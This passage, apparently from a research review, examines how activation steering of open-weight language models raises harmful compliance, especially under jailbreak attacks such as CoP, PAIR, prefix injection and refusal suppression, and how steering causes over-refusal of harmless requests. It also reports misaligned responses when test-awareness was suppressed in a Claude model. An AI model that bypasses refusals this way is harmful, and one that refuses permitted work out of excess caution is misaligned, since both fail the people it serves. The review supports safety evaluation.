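| Gemma-7B-it | JSON | 15.5% | 90.25% |

On direct requests, compliance steering raised harmful compliance by 16 to 36.5 points, and JSON steering raised it by 11.5 to 18 points. With 400 requests, sampling error cannot explain increases this large.

The benefits were sometimes small compared with the rise in harmful compliance. Compliance steering cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but raised the number of harmful requests it answered from 8 to 154. The benefit was larger for Gemma-7B, whose refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1% while its harmful answers rose from 13 to 102. JSON steering raised Llama-3-8B's share of valid JSON by six points and its harmful compliance by 18.

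The way the researchers chose the steering strength probably made the compliance result worse. They tried several strengths on Llama-3-8B, looking for one that kept refusals low without reducing the quality of ordinary answers. But they measured refusals on harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, so the procedure favoured a strength that causes the harmful compliance the study set out to detect. A developer who tuned the same vector only on harmless requests might have chosen a lower strength, particularly with a model that had so few false refusals to remove. The JSON vector does not have this problem, because a formula set its strength and the researchers chose its layer by searching for the most valid JSON.

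A second benchmark, SORRY-Bench, supports the compliance result more firmly than the JSON result. Scored by a judge model trained for that benchmark, compliance steering lowered the refusal rate on harmful questions by 7 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, 56 in Llama-3-8B and 22 in Gemma-7B. JSON steering lowered it by only 4, 3 and 5 points. Scored by a general-purpose refusal detector, the drops from JSON steering were 10, 2 and 15 points. The two scoring methods also disagreed about the unsteered Llama-3-8B, whose refusal rate on the harmful questions was 86% by the trained judge and just 25% by the detector. JSON steering clearly weakens refusal somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the methods disagree so much. The highest estimate of the effect comes from HarmBench, which includes copyright requests and uses its own classifier.

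Two other models were tested with only the compliance vector, on 50 requests. Harmful answers rose from zero to one in a version of Llama-3-8B with extra protection against jailbreaks, and from zero to three in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Increases this small could easily be chance. Under the CoP attack, the same vector raised the number of successful attacks from 26 to 35 on the Llama model and from 31 to 42 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is better evidence that it weakened these models too.

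Xiong and colleagues call steering a force multiplier for attacks. On the three main models, CoP alone already succeeded on 71% to 77% of requests, and steering added 8.5 to 22.5 points. That is about what compliance steering added to direct requests on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and much less than it added on Llama-3-8B. The multiplying effect is easier to see in the number of requests on which the attack failed, which compliance steering cut by about three-quarters in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and by about a third in Llama-3-8B. A model that resists most attacks could therefore lose much of its remaining protection even if the overall attack success rate rises only modestly.

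The attack figures are also less stable than the direct ones. CoP adapts its wording to each target, so the steered and unsteered models do not receive the same prompts. Results for Llama-3-8B with the original compliance vector also differ between two tables. Its rate under attack is 81.25% in the main results, where steering adds about 10 points, but 93% in a separate test of a safety-aware version of the vector, where steering adds 20. The direct rates barely differ (2% and 38.5% in the main results, 4% and 36% in the separate test). Two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, also succeeded more often against a steered Llama-2-7B, but on 50 requests the JSON vector added only two successes for one attack and three for the other.

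All these numbers come from the February 2026 preprint, which in places gives attack success rates as high as 99%, although no rate in its tables exceeds 94.25%. Xiong and colleagues keep the more modest "over 80%" in the abstract of the later conference version. They also soften the claim that harmless steering "systematically" erodes the safety margin, writing instead that it "can erode" it. The softer wording fits the evidence better because the size of the loss varies so much between vectors and models.

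The preprint's main weakness is that it has no random-direction control. Some of the rise under JSON steering may come from disturbing the activations in any direction, and it is unclear how much.

### Trait vectors

Steering with vectors for personality traits and attitudes can raise or lower harmful compliance. Li and colleagues tested nine such vectors, including ones for sycophancy, openness, corrigibility, a tendency to hallucinate and hostility to LGBTQ rights. They chose traits with no explicit link to refusal and built the vectors by contrastive activation addition. They tested six models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both without steering and at three positive and three negative steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and the compliance rate covers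 only the comprehensible ones.

They sent each request directly and also with two simple fixed-template attacks. Prefix injection dictates how the reply must begin, and refusal suppression forbids the wording that refusals normally use. The average size of the change from baseline across all traits and strengths, whether the rate rose or fell, shows how much the attacks matter.

| Model | Direct requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
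|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 points | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 points | 5.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 points | 13.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 points | 20.6 points | 15.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 points | 12.7 points | 17.9 points |

On direct requests, harmful compliance changed by an average of two to four percentage points, and even the larger changes were typically under 15 points. An average-sized change is too small to establish for any one vector on a benchmark of this size. Together, the changes are more convincing because they correlate closely with how far each vector points along the refusal direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

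The largest changes reported in Li and colleagues' abstract, a rise of up to 57 points and a fall of up to 50, come from tests that used attacks. Compliance can fall by 50 points only if the unsteered model complies at least half the time, and these models do not do that when asked directly. A caption in the preprint attributes a rise from 4% to 42% in Qwen2.5-14B to steering towards self-awareness alone, with no attack. That rise is far outside the range the text gives for direct requests, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

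Steering towards sycophancy, openness or self-awareness generally raised harmful compliance. Steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights, or towards coordinating with other AI systems, lowered it. Reversing the sign of the vector roughly reversed the effect. Developers are more likely to want less sycophancy than more, and subtracting the sycophancy vector should make a model somewhat safer. But subtracting the vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights, to make a model more tolerant, should make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Developers might guess the effect of sycophancy from its name, but they would be unlikely to guess the effect of hostility to LGBTQ rights.

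A vector that lowers the harmful-compliance rate can still do harm, because it can also make a model refuse ordinary requests more often. Harmful compliance can also fall when developers steer for that purpose. In Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, steering several models, including Llama-3.3-70B, towards the persona of a helpful assistant reduced the rate of harmful responses. Anthropic warns that steering models this way constantly could hurt their abilities.

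Li and colleagues' results only roughly support their conclusion that larger models are more sensitive to steering, and only when the models are under attack. Within the Qwen family, combining steering with either attack changed harmful compliance much more in the 14B and 32B models than in the 3B model, although prefix injection had its largest effect at 14B. On direct requests, the change did not grow with model size, and it was smallest in the 32B model.

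In a separate study, Aravindan and colleagues found a larger effect from a single trait. They steered Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility, which a safety-minded developer might well want, and harmful compliance on 320 direct HarmBench requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%, an increase of 16.3 points, or about 52 requests. They picked corrigibility and survival instinct because both have strong side effects, so the increase is probably above average for trait vectors. The high baseline may matter too. A model that already answers more than a quarter of the requests is probably close to answering many others, so modest steering is enough to make it comply with them.

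Neither trait study compares its vectors with random directions. Li and colleagues also ran each setting only once, always taking the model's most likely next token. They therefore cannot tell a small effect of the trait from the small effect that any vector of similar length would have. This matters most for the direct requests, where their average changes are no larger than the rates Korznikov and colleagues found with random directions.

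### Which of the increases are surprising

The largest increase in harmful compliance on direct requests, 36.5 points in Llama-3-8B, comes from a vector built to suppress refusal. One could reasonably argue that this is the intended effect extending further than planned. Refusal depends heavily on a single direction, so a vector built by contrasting refusals with compliant replies could be expected to weaken refusal of harmful requests too.

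Xiong and colleagues partly concede this. They describe fewer refusals of harmless requests as the intended benefit and count only the loss of refusals on harmful requests as the side effect. They built the vector from harmless instructions alone, so a developer could not tell from the data that harmful requests would be affected. Even if a specialist would have foreseen the loss, it is just as serious for someone deciding whether to deploy such a vector. But the result is weak evidence that steering in general is unsafe, and including it in an average across studies would be misleading.

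The rise in harmful compliance under random steering is less surprising than it first appears, because refusal was already known to be easy to undo, as *Rogue Scalpel* acknowledges. The paper presents as new the finding that a legitimate user experimenting with activations can cause the failure, since earlier work had mostly assumed an attacker. Among the traits, the results for sycophancy and openness are intuitive, since an agreeable model is more likely to agree to a harmful request.

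The JSON vector's effect is harder to dismiss, because the vector has no connection with refusal or agreeableness, its strength was not tuned on refusals, and it raised harmful compliance on all three models. JSON steering changed Llama-2-7B's harmful compliance by 11.5 points, while trait vectors changed it by 1.5 points on average in the tests of Li and colleagues, though the two studies used different requests and judges. The type of vector therefore seems to matter a great deal, even among vectors with no obvious connection to safety.

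Xiong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B complied with 20% of harmful requests when steered with the JSON vector, but they did not test a random vector of the same length, so it is unclear how much the JSON vector's direction matters. The first version of Korznikov and colleagues' paper found that strong random steering made the same model comply with 17% of harmful requests. Those random vectors were very long, while the JSON vector adds only enough to imitate a prompt that asks for JSON, so its direction probably does contribute. Testing a random vector of equal length on the same 400 requests would settle the question and take little compute.

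For direct requests and vectors unrelated to refusal, the typical rise in harmful compliance appears to be a few points, but some ordinary vectors produce rises of ten to twenty, and the worst of 1,000 features produced 35. A developer cannot tell from a vector's name how large the rise will be. The compliance vector is a separate case. It is a known hazard, and developers should measure how much it raises harmful compliance before using it.

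### What these models leave untested

Nearly all the models in these four studies date from 2023 or 2024, and all have public weights. Most have between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. The largest, at 70 billion, was tested only with random steering. Newer models may refuse more robustly, or steering may weaken their refusals more, as it did for the larger Qwen models under attack. Results on Llama 2 don't establish either possibility. In the one 2025 model that Xiong and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-20B, refusal weakened little on direct requests and considerably under attack, but 50 requests are too few to support a firm conclusion.

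The studies also tested each model without the separate input and output filters that companies often add when they deploy one. Those filters may catch some of the harmful answers that a weakened model gives. The benchmarks consist of isolated requests, so they don't measure how a steered model behaves over a long conversation or when it acts as an agent with tools.

Some frontier developers steer their own models during safety testing. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. This sometimes raised the rate of misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of an interpretability research programme, puts the change at 0% to 8%. Misaligned responses in such tests are not the same as harmful answers to direct requests, so the 8% can't be compared with the rates above.

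The figure also has two possible explanations. Steering may have revealed behaviour that the model would show whenever it did not recognise a test, or steering itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Control vectors can help to distinguish the two, because an unrelated vector of equal strength should disturb the model without changing its recognition of tests. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute ran numerous controls of this kind alongside the vectors meant to suppress test recognition, according to gentic.news, when it replicated the steering method from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model.

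## Over-refusal: when a steered model rejects harmless requests

A steering vector can lower the harmful-compliance rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. To detect this, researchers also measure the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and compare it with the unsteered model's rate. A refusal counts as false if the model could have given a safe and helpful answer. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

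### Which harmless requests to use

Most chat models almost never refuse everyday instructions, such as those in Alpaca, a 2023 collection from Stanford researchers. Cui and colleagues explain that false refusals mostly occur on borderline requests, close to the point where a model switches from answering to refusing. A test on Alpaca can therefore miss a moderate increase in caution, though it would detect a steering vector strong enough to make the model refuse everything.

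Pseudo-harmful prompts lie closer to the point where the model switches from answering to refusing. The hand-written questions in *XSTest* include one about how to kill (stop) a running Python program. The paper attributes refusals of such questions to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word like "kill" regardless of its meaning in the sentence.

Later benchmarks use language models to produce many more prompts. One of them, PHTest, contains 3,260 prompts, according to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025). *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) gives a question about killing a mosquito as a typical PHTest prompt and reports that many defences against harmful requests increased false refusals on the benchmark. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had a lightly safeguarded model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five requests meant to be harmless. Three other models then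 voted on whether the results were harmless. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used one model to write prompts that look dangerous and another to judge whether they are. They also compared how often the same group of models refuses the prompts in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Source of the prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People | 12.1% |
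| PHTest | 3,260 | Language models, aimed at particular target models | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Language models rewriting harmful requests | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | Language models refining prompts over several rounds | 40.5% |

FalseReject has the highest rate partly because Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test group refused it. Cui and colleagues used a similar filter to pick a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench. These sets reveal differences between models well, but they don't show how often ordinary users encounter false refusals. A 10% rate on one benchmark also isn't comparable to a 10% rate on another. A steering study avoids both problems if it uses the same prompts with and without the vector and reports the change.

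Some prompts in these sets may be harmful. In a check against expert labels, the three models that screened OR-Bench accepted 16% of the harmful requests. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before screening, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, which consists of prompts that several models refused, because models are more likely to refuse harmful requests.

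### Refusals, partial answers and full answers

A model can also respond to a harmless request with a guarded answer that leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort responses into direct refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. A safe partial answer recognises the possible danger and avoids harmful content but still helps with the request. They combine the three labels into what they call the Useful Safety Rate, which has one formula for each kind of request:

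rate on harmless requests = (full answers + safe partial answers) / harmless requests

rate on harmful requests = (refusals + safe partial answers) / harmful requests

Both formulas count a safe partial answer in the model's favour. Counting partial answers as refusals instead can raise the false-refusal rate substantially. On the FalseReject test set, Llama-3.1-405B gave full answers to 56.3% of the harmless prompts and full or partial answers to 74.6%. Its false-refusal rate is about 25% if partial answers count as answers and about 44% if they count as refusals. Partial answers made up roughly 30% to 40% of responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 models, but less than 15% of those from OpenAI's GPT models.

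Steering could easily turn full answers into partial ones. A judge with only two labels will count partial answers either as full answers, which hides the change, or as refusals, which exaggerates it. It is therefore better to report the shares of full answers, partial answers and refusals at each steering strength.

Judges detect refusals more reliably than harmful content. In a check for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three researchers labelled a model's responses to all 450 XSTest prompts. Where all three agreed, the WildGuard classifier gave the same label for 96.3% of responses, and phrase matching did so for 90.0%. The researchers disagreed with each other on about 11% of the responses, typically ones that gave partial help. In one, the model declined to give specific advice on bed bugs, then offered general information about them. WildGuard labelled that response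 a refusal, so false-refusal rates based on this classifier probably include some partial answers.

### Telling caution from poor discrimination

A model can reach a false-refusal rate of 0% by answering everything, so Cui and colleagues added 600 harmful requests to OR-Bench to catch models that do so. They tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. A low harmful-compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at telling the two kinds of request apart, since a model can reach 0% by refusing everything.

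The threshold picture from the start of the report, in which a model refuses any request whose perceived-harm score is above a threshold T, helps to separate caution from discrimination. Suppose that the scores of each kind of request follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Then:

harmful-compliance rate = Φ(T − average score of harmful requests)

false-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(T − average score of harmless requests)

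Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Let the harmless scores average 0, the harmful scores average 3, and the threshold be 1.5. Each average is then 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold, and both error rates are Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. The table shows how two kinds of steering damage would change them.

| | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Harmful compliance | False refusal |
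|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| All scores fall by 1 | −1 | 2 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0 | 2 | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Harmful compliance rises to 30.9% in both cases. When all scores fall, the model has become less cautious but still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as before. When only the harmful scores fall, it distinguishes them less well. Telling these cases apart requires measuring over-refusal as well as harmful compliance.

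Signal detection theory, a body of work on how observers separate signals from noise, has a measure of discrimination called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z is the inverse of Φ. In the example, d′ is 3 without steering, 3 after the general fall and 2 after the fall in harmful scores alone. A developer could undo the general fall completely by adding 1 to every score. When only the harmful scores fall, no adjustment of the threshold can restore the lost discrimination. Moving the threshold to 1 would make the two error rates equal, but at 15.9% each, more than twice their original level.

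The same model shows why ordinary instructions reveal little about over-refusal. Suppose that Alpaca instructions average −2 on the harm scale and pseudo-harmful prompts average 1. If steering raises every score by 1, the false-refusal rate rises from 0.02% to 0.6% on Alpaca and from 30.9% to 69.1% on the pseudo-harmful prompts. The steered language model would still have a better than even chance of refusing none of 100 Alpaca instructions.

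Real scores need not be normally distributed, and we can't tell from the two rates whether the scores fell or the threshold rose. But measurements on models that read images give a similar pattern. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) asked a model how to make the object in a picture, which was either harmless, such as a chair, or dangerous, such as a weapon. They scored each response by how closely its opening resembled a typical refusal. Without further instructions, the scores for both kinds of picture clustered near zero. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised both sets of scores, so the instruction alone mainly made the model more cautious. When they also added a short description of the picture, the scores for dangerous objects rose much more than those for harmless ones, so the model distinguished better between the two.

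### How both rates change with steering strength

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measures how often Gemma-2-9B refuses 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts when steered towards refusing, along each of the paper's 11 refusal directions and at four strengths. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind, so the 50% baselines don't show how often Gemma normally refuses. The table gives the range across the 11 directions.

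| Steering strength α | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% | 65–74 points |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% | 16–57 points |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% | 0–47 points |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% | 0–10 points |

The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts measures how selectively a direction raises refusal of harmful ones. It is widest at moderate steering strength and closes as the model begins to refuse everything. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B show the same saturation. The main results give only one strength for each model, and at that strength at least nine of the 11 directions made the model refuse 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts.

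The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests can shrink even when the model still distinguishes them equally well. In the threshold example, raising all scores by 3 would make the model refuse almost every harmful request and 93.3% of harmless ones. The gap would shrink from 87 points to 7, but d′ would still be 3. Gemma, however, does seem to lose some discrimination. For the direction based on requests beyond its abilities, d′ is about 2.0 at strength 10, 1.6 at strength 30 and 1.1 at strength 60. These values are rough because the calculation assumes normally distributed scores, which are unlikely in a test set chosen for its mix of right and wrong responses.

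Comparing directions at full strength also makes them look more alike than they are. The paper's main results for Gemma use a strength of 100, where refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts have little room to differ between directions. At strength 30, the direction from refusals of professional advice made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 82% of harmless ones. The direction from incomplete requests had a much better trade-off, with rates of 92% and 38%. The finding that all refusal directions have nearly the same trade-off therefore holds best at strengths no developer would want to use.

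The paper describes both rates as rising with strength, but the rate for harmless prompts first falls from 50% to between 20% and 29% before rising. Adding a refusal vector should not make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts. The choice of test prompts may explain part of the drop. The unsteered model had refused half of the harmless prompts, some perhaps only narrowly, so a small disturbance could have reversed those refusals. However, Gemma still refused 44% to 52% of the harmless prompts when the researchers steered it gently with directions built from sparse-autoencoder features, so a small disturbance does not always have this effect. Until someone explains the drop, the rise from strength 10 upwards is better evidence than the comparison with the baseline.

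### Trait vectors with opposite effects

Vectors not intended to affect refusal can also change how often a model refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues studied nine personality and attitude vectors and measured false refusals for two of them, testing the Qwen models on the harmless half of JailbreakBench. The false-refusal rate fell as they increased the strength of the self-awareness vector, but rose sharply with the vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights.

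Steering towards self-awareness raised harmful compliance and lowered over-refusal, while steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights did the opposite. A general change in caution would produce this pattern. A developer who looked only at harmful compliance would conclude that steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights makes a model safer, when much of the apparent gain comes from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

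This evidence is limited. Li and colleagues present the false-refusal rates as curves without exact values, so it is hard to calculate whether discrimination also changed. They chose the two vectors because these lie at opposite ends of the range of alignment with the refusal direction, so the other seven could have much smaller effects. Finally, the published instructions for their judge include labels for safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible responses but not for refusals, so it is unclear how the judge separated refused harmless requests from answered ones, since both would be safe.

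### Steering towards refusal with an autoencoder feature

Some developers may want to increase refusal to make a model more resistant to attacks. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked for features that were active while the model refused one plainly dangerous request, and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals. They fixed its value at 10 or 12 while the model answered prompts from XSTest and from WildGuard's dataset, which includes jailbreaks. For comparison, they also tried a written instruction to consider safety before answering.

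| Change to Phi-3 Mini | Harmful refused, WildGuard | Harmless refused, WildGuard | Harmful refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 90.5% | 21.6% |
| Written safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 96.5% | 55.2% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 92.0% | 36.4% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 94.0% | 45.6% |

On the WildGuard prompts, holding the feature at 10 raised refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The model then refused two in five harmless requests, which would make it unusable for most purposes, though O'Brien and colleagues call this setting the best balance. The trade-off was worse on XSTest. The unsteered model already refused most of the harmful prompts there, so the feature added only three correct refusals on 200 harmful prompts, along with 37 false refusals on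 250 harmless ones.

Most of this is a general increase in caution, but judging by the rates, the model also seems to get somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On the WildGuard prompts, d′, which measures this ability, falls from 1.8 without steering to 1.6 with the feature at 10 and 1.3 with it at 12. The written instruction lowers it to 1.4, so by this measure steering at 10 was no worse than prompting. On XSTest, d′ falls from 2.1 to 1.8 at 10 and 1.7 at 12, but there are so few prompts that sampling error could account for much of the difference.

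A smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B gave better results. Steering one feature raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and of harmless ones from 3.1% to 11.9%, while d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two, barely changed. The paper also reports that false refusals on XSTest rose from 8% to 60.65%. The second figure is doubtful because it is identical to the steered model's score on a mathematics test in the same table, and no whole number of refusals out of 250 prompts gives 60.65%.

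Steering also made Phi-3 Mini less accurate on harmless prompts, which the false-refusal rate doesn't measure. With the feature at 10, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 82.5% to 70.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 12, both scores were about 36%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the responses to these tests. The model answered the questions but got more of them wrong, and on MMLU it came to strongly favor option C. Amplifying an unrelated feature for Western philosophy also lowered accuracy, in some cases by more, so the damage isn't specific to steering for refusal.

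## Selectivity: scoring whether steering changes only what it should

Selectivity is the degree to which steering changes the target behaviour and nothing else. It is separate from effectiveness, which is how far the target behaviour moved. Fluency and general ability are parts of selectivity, but a steering vector can produce the intended behaviour and preserve both while still weakening the model's refusals. A selectivity score means little without the size of the target effect, because a vector that does nothing is perfectly selective.

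### Three levels of selectivity

Goyal and Daumé, who call selectivity "specificity", divide it into three levels. The general level covers abilities unrelated to the target, such as writing fluently or doing arithmetic. The control level covers behaviour closely related to the target. The robust level covers that same behaviour under changed conditions, such as a jailbreak attack. For a vector meant to reduce over-refusal, the related behaviour is refusing harmful requests, so the control level uses direct requests and the robust level uses similar requests with a jailbreak added.

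At every level, the score is the metric after steering minus the metric before:

Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

A higher value is better for every metric m, so a negative Δ is a sign of damage. The safety metric, for example, is one minus the harm score from the classifier Llama Guard 2. A safety of 0.97 means that roughly 3% of replies were harmful.

Deciding which behaviours are related to the target takes judgement. Refusing harmful requests is clearly related to over-refusal, but JSON formatting has no obviously related behaviour, and a vector for it still weakened refusal. Every steering vector therefore needs testing for harmful compliance.

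Researchers have rarely tested selectivity beyond the general level. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering papers and benchmarks. Eight checked fluency or general performance, two checked related behaviour (one only partly), and none tested whether that behaviour held up under attack.

### The over-refusal experiment

Goyal and Daumé steered Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse fewer harmless requests. They used 256 training and 100 validation examples, with pseudo-harmful prompts from PHTest, harmful requests from JailbreakBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They compared five methods: difference in means, a linear probe (a classifier's weights), a supervised vector (optimised directly on example replies), ReFT-r1 and partial orthogonalisation.

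ReFT-r1 combines the training goals of the probe and the supervised vector. Partial orthogonalisation computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, removes some of their overlap from the first, and then removes the resulting direction from the model's activations. It adds no vector, so it has no steering strength to set.

All five methods in the main experiment had some built-in protection. Partial orthogonalisation has it by design, and for the other four, the researchers added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of wanted behaviour. Results were similar without the added refusal examples.

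The target effect is the rise in the share of pseudo-harmful prompts that the model answers, measured on PHTest and on the hard subset of OR-Bench. The attack test combines 25 jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the unsteered model's scores in the first row and changes from those scores in the rows below.

| Method | PHTest answered | OR-Bench answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, direct requests | Safety, jailbreak attacks |
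|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised vector | +0.04 | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

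Safety on direct requests mostly stayed near its baseline of 0.97, except with the linear probe, which lowered it by 10 percentage points and so raised harmful replies from about 3% to 13%. Under attack, every method lowered safety by 19 to 30 points, from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. The paper's text reports this as a drop of 35% to 55%, which is relative to the baseline and can't be compared with percentage-point changes from other studies.

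The other three models show the same contrast. Each cell gives the unsteered score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | PHTest answered | Safety, direct requests | Safety, jailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
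| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04 for all) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

Steering reduced safety under attack in all 20 combinations of model and method. The claim that it preserves safety on direct requests is weaker. On Llama-3.2-3B, three of the five methods lowered safety on these requests by a statistically significant 7 or 8 points, more than doubling the share of harmful replies.

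The supervised vector on Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest loss under attack, 5 points, but it also cut the model's MMLU score by 29 points and its GSM8K score by 17, and it barely reduced over-refusal. A developer who looked only at the safety columns would have picked this vector, even though it did the most damage elsewhere.

Two features of the experiment limit its precision. The paper drew both training and test requests from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100 harmful requests, yet it reports 500 test queries per evaluation. It is therefore unclear how much the training and test sets overlap. The comparison also has no random-vector control.

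The same pattern appears outside refusal. In a second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, agreement with the passage rose by 17 to 22 points, and accuracy without any passage changed by no more than 6 points. But when the passage was on a related topic and irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell by 21 to 25 points from 46%. Steering had made the model easier to mislead, which a test without distracting passages would not have shown.

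### How the attack test changes a verdict

Two of the methods on Llama-3.2-3B make a close comparison.

| Change on Llama-3.2-3B | Difference in means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| PHTest answered | +0.32 | +0.29 |
| OR-Bench answered | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Safety, direct requests | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Safety, jailbreak attacks | −0.15 | −0.08 |

Without the last row, difference in means would be the better method. It makes the model answer more harmless requests than the linear probe does, by 3 to 6 points, and reduces safety on direct requests by the same amount. But the jailbreak results in the last row make the linear probe the better choice for any developer who expects attacks. The unsteered model gave harmful replies to 8% of the jailbreak prompts. That share rose to 23% with difference in means and 16% with the linear probe, or about 375 and 200 extra harmful replies, respectively,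 in the 2,500 trials.

Partial orthogonalisation may be a better choice than either. It raised both measures of the target effect by 28 points and slightly raised safety on direct requests, but lowered safety under attack by 9 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe had the largest losses of all five methods, so the comparison does not show that linear probes are safer in general.

### What a single score leaves out

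Reducing such a table to one average can hide a loss of safety. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average of the six changes (both over-refusal tests, MMLU, GSM8K and the two safety tests) is 7.0 points for difference in means and 6.7 for the linear probe. Difference in means again scores higher, even though the average includes its loss under attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, partial orthogonalisation looks like a clear success with an average of +6.5 points, although 25 more in every 100 attacks succeed. Its large gain on OR-Bench offsets the loss of safety in the average.

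The score in Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a widely used steering benchmark, makes this kind of compensation harder. The benchmark tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

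score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0 instead of the 1.33 an ordinary average would give. But none of the ratings concerns safety, so a fluent, relevant and fully harmful answer would earn top marks for relevance and fluency. Goyal and Daumé also object that the benchmark rewards forcing a concept into answers where it doesn't belong, which makes it hard to define an unwanted change.

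Wu and colleagues found that prompting outperformed every steering method on this score, that fine-tuning came second, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result for autoencoders, reporting that they can outperform simple baselines. These rankings are not evidence about refusal.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, designed a benchmark around side effects instead. They steer a model on refusal, hallucination or bias, then test it on 18 datasets that also cover sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. Two formulas summarise the results. For a dataset with score y before steering and y′ after, both between 0 and 1:

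effectiveness = average over target datasets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √[average over all other datasets of (y′ − y)²]

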